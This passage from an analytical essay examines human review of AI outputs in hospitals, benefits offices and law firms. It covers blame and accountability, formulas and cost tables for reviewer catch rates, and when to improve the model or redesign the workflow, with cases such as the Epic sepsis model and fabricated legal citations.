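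However, a regulator could demand more under the existing wording. The AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, and 545 errors are good evidence that they can't. The Commission must also publish guidelines on Articles 12 to 15, 25 and 26, and could use them to recommend planted errors or random checks. The EU's highest court took a similar approach to data-protection law in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's automated score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. A lender's final signature therefore did not necessarily take the case outside the rules.

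Measuring the catch rate could become another formality if an office planted only obvious errors, but it would at least produce a number that outsiders can question. Green, the critic of oversight rules cited earlier, would go further and require evidence before an agency relies on reviewers at all.

Some of the rules are useful. A duty to suspend a risky system can stop harm that reviewers never notice, and a requirement to disclose accuracy gives a buyer a claim to test. Both duties leave the deployer free to choose a better model, a better workflow or both. A rule that only requires a person to approve each decision favours human review over other fixes, even where review doesn't work.

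### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The person protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, but a light in the control room had misled them. The light went out when the system signalled a valve to close, even though the valve had stuck open.

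A later crash shows why blame can be hard to divide. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking in that mode and had cut the staff in each car from two to one. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators gave her distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising operators poorly and not guarding against their complacency. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but she had no control over the braking, the staffing or the software.

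A doctor who approves 60 AI-written notes a day could end up in the same position. A note with the wrong drug would carry the doctor's name, even though the hospital set the number of patients and the developer's system made the error. Gitau notes that the AI Act requires monitoring and traceability but does not settle how to divide responsibility among the clinician, the developer and the institution.

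Supporters of a named reviewer reply that injured people need someone they can hold accountable. A patient can complain to a doctor's licensing board and sue for negligence, but may never learn which company's model wrote the note. Lawyers can't escape court sanctions for invented citations by blaming the chatbot. A remedy can be harder to get when no person made the decision. People accused by Michigan's computer waited until 2022 for a ruling that they could seek damages from the state.

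Accountability may also make people more careful. In an experiment published in 2000 by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, students using an automated aid in a simulated flying task made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Those students had time to check their instruments, so a doctor who can't hear the recording or spend another minute on the note has much less room to improve, even if she fears a lawsuit.

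The two arguments conflict only if the named person is the only one who can be held responsible. A hospital can be liable for its own staffing decisions as well as for its doctors' mistakes. A new EU product liability directive will also let people injured by defective software claim compensation from its developer without proving negligence, if the product went on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers injuries and damaged property but not a wrongly refused benefit, so a benefits claimant would still need a way to challenge the office.

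An organisation can name a reviewer for each decision and a manager for the whole workflow. The manager should be able to lower the caseload, change the threshold and switch the tool off. A doctor who approves the wrong drug after checking the note against a recording should answer for the error, but the manager should answer for it if the doctor had only 20 seconds and no recording.

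## How to choose between the two repairs

A manager who can change the threshold, the caseload and the contract with the developer has to decide which to change first. The choice depends on where cases go wrong and on a few rates that an organisation can estimate from its own work. In the procedure below, the manager works these out, estimates the cost of each repair, changes one part at a time and then measures again.

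### Find where cases go wrong

The organisation should draw real cases at random, including some in which the tool produced nothing, and have someone establish the right answer to each without seeing the tool's output. For every case that ended badly, that person then records where it went wrong.

| Where the case failed | Example | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output accepted | A caseworker approves a decision based on a misread date | Either repair, depending on the rates |
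| Right output ignored | A doctor dismisses a correct warning about a drug | Workflow, unless most warnings are false |
| Right output too late | An alert arrives after treatment has begun | Workflow if the output sat in a queue, model if the tool was slow to detect the problem |
| Wrong question asked | A tool predicts something staff can't act on | Redefine the task or stop using the tool |

Making a model more accurate doesn't help if it predicts the wrong thing. In *Why Health AI Implementations Fail*, Singh distinguishes the risk that a patient will return to hospital from the chance that staff could prevent it. A hospital that wants fewer readmissions needs the second prediction. Reinmund and colleagues give an example from child welfare, where caseworkers may be worried about immediate danger while the tool predicts the long-term risk of another referral.

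A single case can involve two failures. If an alert came late and the nurse would have ignored it anyway, delivering alerts sooner won't help by itself, so the record should show both failures.

### Estimate the rates

The organisation then needs the model's error rate (e), the reviewers' catch rate (c) and their wrong-override rate (w). A random sample of 300 outputs from the running example would contain about 15 errors. If reviewers had corrected nine of them, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 84%. Planting known errors would narrow that range faster. The wrong-override rate has to come from the same reviewers in the same period, because reviewers can raise their catch rate by rejecting more outputs, including correct ones. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that a checker that rejected everything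 would detect every error.

The rate of serious errors needs to be measured separately from the overall error rate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that a weighted average can rank one system above another even if it does worse on the errors that matter most. For example, a benefits office could cut its overall error rate by fixing misspelt addresses, even if it also wrongly stopped more payments.

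The catch rate also varies from hour to hour. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, participants detected hidden defects more often just after the agent had visibly failed. The increase was smaller if the agent got something right in between. An office that plants several obvious errors in a row will therefore measure the catch rate when its reviewers are most suspicious.

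Reviewers should also be measured at their normal workload. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L the time a proper review takes and C the reviewers' available time. Reviewing 10,000 outputs at three minutes each takes 500 hours, so reviewers with only 400 hours have to skip a fifth of the outputs or hurry. The paper cites research on patent examiners which found that, after promotions that cut their time per application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average.

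### When review reduces errors

Review reduces errors when reviewers remove more errors than they add, that is, when

ec > (1 − e)w.

Adding ew to both sides and dividing by c + w gives the condition stated earlier, e > w/(c + w). The break-even rate is about 1.6% in the running example. If the catch rate were 30%, it would be 0.01/0.31, or about 3.2%.

The two kinds of error may not be equally costly. Let k be the cost of a model error, j the cost of an error that a reviewer introduces, and r the cost of a review. Reviewing every output is worthwhile when

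eck > (1 − e)wj + r, that is, when e > (wj + r)/(ck + wj).

If both kinds of error cost 20 and a review costs 1, review is worthwhile once the model is wrong in more than about 10% of cases, as before. That threshold falls to 1% if the model's typical error stops a valid payment, at a cost of 200, while the reviewers' typical error allows a small overpayment, at a cost of 20. If those two costs are reversed, the threshold is 21%.

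An office that reviews only some outputs needs a rule for choosing which ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* extends Chow's rule to imperfect reviewers. Under the extended rule, the office reviews an output if its probability of being right is below 1 − s − r/k, where s is the chance that it is still wrong after review, r is the cost of a review and k is the cost of an error. If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the cut-off is 93% for simple claims when reviewers leave 2% of them wrong, and 75% for difficult claims when they leave 20% wrong. Difficult claims may need more review, but it is wasted if the reviewers aren't good at them.

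### Price each repair and change one part at a time

Suppose an error costs as much as 100 reviews, and reviewers can raise their catch rate to 80% by spending a quarter longer on each review. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases, excluding the cost of retraining the model.

| Model's error rate | Catch rate | Final errors | Cost of errors and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 295 | 39,500 |
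| 3% | 60% | 217 | 31,700 |
| 3% | 30% | 307 | 40,700 |
| 5% | 80% | 195 | 32,000 |
| 3% | 80% | 157 | 28,200 |
| 3% | No review | 300 | 30,000 |

Either repair alone saves between 7,500 and 8,000, but each saves only about half as much once the office has made the other. An office that can afford both should therefore recalculate the savings from the second after finishing the first. A better model can also make the existing review cost more than it saves. At an error rate of 3% and a catch rate of 60%, review still prevents 83 errors, but this saves 8,300 and the reviews cost 10,000.

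The volume of cases matters because retraining is mostly a one-off cost, while longer reviews add to the cost of every case. If retraining costs 10,000 and the catch rate stays at 60%, retraining pays for itself after about 13,000 cases. A developer with a hundred customers could recover that cost in days, while a small office paying alone might need years.

People often disagree about how much work it takes to put an error right. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests calculating the amount at which the decision would change. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors in every 100 tasks, it is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to put right. Managers may find it easier to agree on whether an error takes more than ten hours to put right than to agree on an exact figure.

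#### Will the catch rate hold?

If the catch rate falls below about 34%, the better model leaves the office worse off. At 30%, reviewers add more errors than they remove, since the model alone would make 300 errors and the office ends up with 307.

Some evidence suggests that people check less when they have a better model. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 job applications. Some had an AI that was right about 85% of the time and others had one that was right about 75% of the time, and all of them knew how accurate theirs was. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications and made less accurate decisions. Most of the effect came from more experienced recruiters. Both AIs were wrong far more often than the tool in the running example, so it is uncertain how much, if at all, checking would fall there. Preventing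 that fall may also be expensive. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer.

The catch rate can fall even if reviewers are as careful as ever. Suppose half of the model's 500 errors are easy to spot, and reviewers catch 90% of those and 30% of the rest. If retraining removes 200 of the easy errors, reviewers catch 120 of the 300 that remain. The catch rate drops from 60% to 40%, and the office ends up with 277 final errors instead of the 217 it would have had at the old rate. Removing 200 of the hard errors instead would have left 157.

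Lijo uses a mathematical model to predict how a sensible worker would weigh the time spent checking an AI's work against the harm from missed errors. While the AI is wrong often enough to be worth checking, this worker lets through the same share of errors however accurate the AI is. A better AI therefore saves checking time but doesn't improve the final work, whereas making outputs quicker to check does. Lijo tested some of the predictions, but only on an AI reviewer. When told that drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. This is weak evidence about people, but an office can easily check whether an upgrade has reduced its final errors or only its review times.

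#### Testing a change

An office can measure a new model's error rate by running it on old cases, but it has to measure the catch rate in live work, ideally by giving the new model to some randomly chosen reviewers while the others keep the old one. If the office changes the model, the screen and the training together, it won't know which change helped.

Holding one part fixed is easier in a simulation. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulates raising reviewers' success rate from 60% to 100%. The number of jurisdictions that met the target rose from 17 to 21 when reviewers checked only the cases the AI had flagged, and from 24 to 27 when ordinary review continued as well. But the simulated reviewers do not become less careful when the AI improves.

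Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a way to choose a workflow without testing every possible one. They measured how often online participants correctly judged a statement as true or false after seeing each level of the AI's stated probability. Where the AI was confident, people who saw its assessment did worse than the AI alone. The researchers therefore predicted that the best policy was to let the AI decide those cases and give people the rest. In a second experiment, this policy was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% when people decided everything with the AI's help. All five policies tested came within 1.6 percentage points of their predicted accuracy.

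Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o as the fact-checker. The best policy would still send some cases to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. They needed no new participants because they assumed that people would respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model gave it. Dell'Acqua's findings on recruiters give some reason to doubt this assumption, so an office should treat such an estimate as a forecast and check it.

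### Measure again

Every model update calls for new estimates of all three rates, but problems can also appear without an update. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems in use, found that a model's confidence could become miscalibrated while the model still ranked patients well. Workflow changes could also lower performance, even when the patients were much the same. Hospitals may notice such problems late because they have to wait for outcomes, which typically took 3 to 14 days for the sepsis model in the study. A benefits office that learns of its mistakes through appeals could wait months, so it needs regular random checks as well.

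An office that wants to stop reviewing the model's outputs should first show that the model's error rate is below the break-even point. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.6%, the office needs about 180 randomly chosen outputs without a single error. A model with a true error rate of 1% would pass that test only about one time in six, so the office may need a larger sample that allows for a few errors. The office has to repeat the test after each model update.

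### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, the catch rate is independent of the model's error rate, but people and models may fail on the same cases. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) points out that if a person and an AI both look for hazards, the system fails only when both miss the same one. An office choosing between two equally accurate models should therefore prefer the one whose errors its staff can recognise.

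Delay can outweigh a small gain in accuracy. If review adds two days to each of 10,000 claims, people wait a total of 20,000 days so the office can avoid 205 errors. That delay may be acceptable for a routine change of address, but not for an emergency payment.

The total also doesn't show who is affected by the errors. A repair might cut total errors from 295 to 195 but double the number affecting people who need an interpreter, from 20 to 40. The office should calculate error rates separately for groups it has reason to worry about, although small groups need larger samples.

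The formula also leaves out accountability. The public may want a judge to decide every sentence even if a model would make fewer mistakes. A court can reasonably accept some extra errors for that reason, but it should find out how many there are, and it shouldn't claim that the judge's review improves accuracy if it doesn't.

### Conditions that favour each repair

| Condition | Favours improving the model | Favours redesigning the workflow |
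|---|---|---|
| Pattern of errors | Many share a cause that retraining can remove | They have many causes, or the case file lacks the necessary information |
| Confidence | The model is often wrong when confident | Most errors have low confidence |
| Cost of checking | The reviewer has to redo the task | A lookup or a short reading settles it |
| Reversibility | The harm is immediate | Somebody can undo the decision in time |
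| Reviewers' time | They already have too little | They have enough, and know things the model doesn't |
| Control of the model | The deployer or a responsive developer can change it | The developer can't or won't |

These conditions can support different repairs. Systematic errors are a reason to retrain the model, for example, but if they all occur on handwritten forms, the office can exclude those forms right away and retrain later. Reviewers who check only doubtful cases will usually miss errors the model makes with high confidence, but a mechanical check can still find some of them. When reviewers are short of time, the most important condition is probably how long an output takes to check, because a quicker check lets them examine more outputs or examine each one properly.

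Sometimes neither repair works without the other. Suppose a fraud tool's confidence barely separates good flags from bad ones, and investigators have time for only a tenth of its flags. If they spent more time on each flag, they would examine even fewer, and a better ranking wouldn't help if they kept taking cases in order of arrival. The office has to improve the model's ranking and change the workflow so that investigators follow it.

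An organisation should stop using a tool for a task if the method is unlawful, nobody can act on the answer, or no affordable combination of repairs does better than the existing process. Tan shows that the comparison with the existing process has to cover the same cases. Suppose a tool handles 8,000 easy claims and gets 2% of them wrong, while staff get 3% of all claims wrong but only 1% of the easy ones. The tool makes 160 errors on the easy claims, where staff would have made 80, even though its error rate is lower than the staff's overall rate. It might still be worth using if it saves enough time, but not to reduce errors.

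The organisation should set its limits before the test. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes a maximum rate for each critical type of error and a limit on reviewers' workload. If no confidence threshold meets all these limits, the system isn't fit to process documents automatically, and nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test results. The organisation should switch off a tool that gives dangerous advice during the repair. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which several sites used even though it recommended unsafe and incorrect cancer treatments.

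### Three cases

#### An alarm that misses most true cases

The Epic sepsis model missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis. A hospital that sampled only its alerts would have missed this, so the sample has to start from patients with sepsis. If a similar alarm detects 33% of these patients and staff act on half of its correct alerts, about 17% of patients with sepsis benefit. Having staff act on every correct alert would raise this to 33%, while a model that detected 80% of patients with sepsis would raise it to 40% even if staff still acted on half of its correct alerts. The hospital should therefore improve or replace the model first.

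It should also check when the alerts arrive. Singh reports that the Epic model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it 63% of the time when predicting the onset of sepsis, but 80% of the time when the test also included predictions made up to three hours after onset. The vendor's own measure gave 88% on the same hospital's data. A buyer who saw only the highest figure might have spent months training nurses to respond to a model that could rarely warn them in time.

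#### Sound alerts that staff ignore

In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, physicians judged most of the serious alerts they reviewed to be appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the advice. A clinic in this position should first have someone examine a sample of the ignored alerts, preferably with access to the patient, to check whether they were right. If most were wrong, the staff had good reason to ignore them, and the model needs repair, not the workflow.

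If the alerts were right, the clinic should ask the staff why they didn't act. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of published studies, recommends checking who receives the output, when it arrives, what that person should do, and whether they can do it within their usual routine. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist* adds that doctors may avoid a tool if nobody has settled who is responsible when they disagree with it. Each of these problems suggests a different change to the workflow, and retraining the model would not fix any of them.

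The clinic still has to watch for wrong advice. Suppose 900 of 1,000 alerts are right and staff follow 20% of all alerts, right or wrong. If coaching raises that rate to 60%, they follow 360 more correct alerts and 40 more wrong ones. The coaching is worthwhile unless following a wrong alert does more than nine times as much harm as following a correct one does good. If only half of the alerts were right, staff would follow 200 more of each.

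#### Fabricated citations

When a lawyer files a brief that cites an invented case, the model has produced a wrong output and the lawyer has accepted it. The firm should start with the workflow, because the model often sounds confident, its developer controls it, and looking up a case takes almost no time or money. Based on the error counts given earlier, a database lookup and a text search could together find at most 73% of such errors.

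Someone has to read the cases to catch the other errors. Tan distinguishes between passing a check and meeting the full requirement, and here the full requirement is that the case supports the argument. A firm could end up worse off if it treats a successful lookup as proof of that support and its lawyers stop reading the cases.

Adding the lookup also changes which model the firm should buy. A new model that invents fewer cases but misdescribes as many real ones is little improvement, because the lookup would have caught the invented ones anyway. The firm should compare models on the errors that get past its checks. If its lawyers don't have time to read the cases a brief relies on, the firm should not use the tool to write that brief.

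### Comparison with published frameworks

Several frameworks also divide failures by their cause. Singh separates problems with the model from problems with the workflow, such as the wrong users, extra work or an ineffective treatment. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* gives separate remedies for failures in the data, in the algorithm, and in how people and AI interact. Reinmund and colleagues arrange eleven problems by where they occur between gathering data and acting on an output. Theirs is the most useful checklist for labelling failed cases because it includes problems that someone reviewing only the output would miss, such as a room that isn't dark enough for eye photographs.

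These frameworks help identify a cause, but an organisation also needs to know how many errors each cause produces and what it would cost to remove them. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, written for clinicians, says that many more tools fail because of bad implementation than because of a weak model. The workflow is therefore a reasonable first guess in a hospital, though it would be the wrong one for a model like Epic's. The categories also overlap, since a weak model that raises many false alarms can lead staff to ignore it.

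Tan's framework differs more, because it assigns a method to each piece of work before anyone uses the tool. If an established program already does the job and AI would add nothing, the firm keeps the program. If AI may produce the result, the firm uses a sound mechanical check if one exists. If not, it uses a confidence threshold tested on past cases or, failing that, an authorised person's judgement. Tan doesn't claim that this person will be right, so a firm that relies on their judgement still needs to measure what share of errors they catch.

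That measurement requires many similar cases, which a benefits office has and an engineer designing a single unusual bridge does not. For one-off work, Tan's approach is more practical than estimating rates. The firm specifies in advance what evidence it will accept, and an engineer decides what to do if the evidence does not meet that standard.
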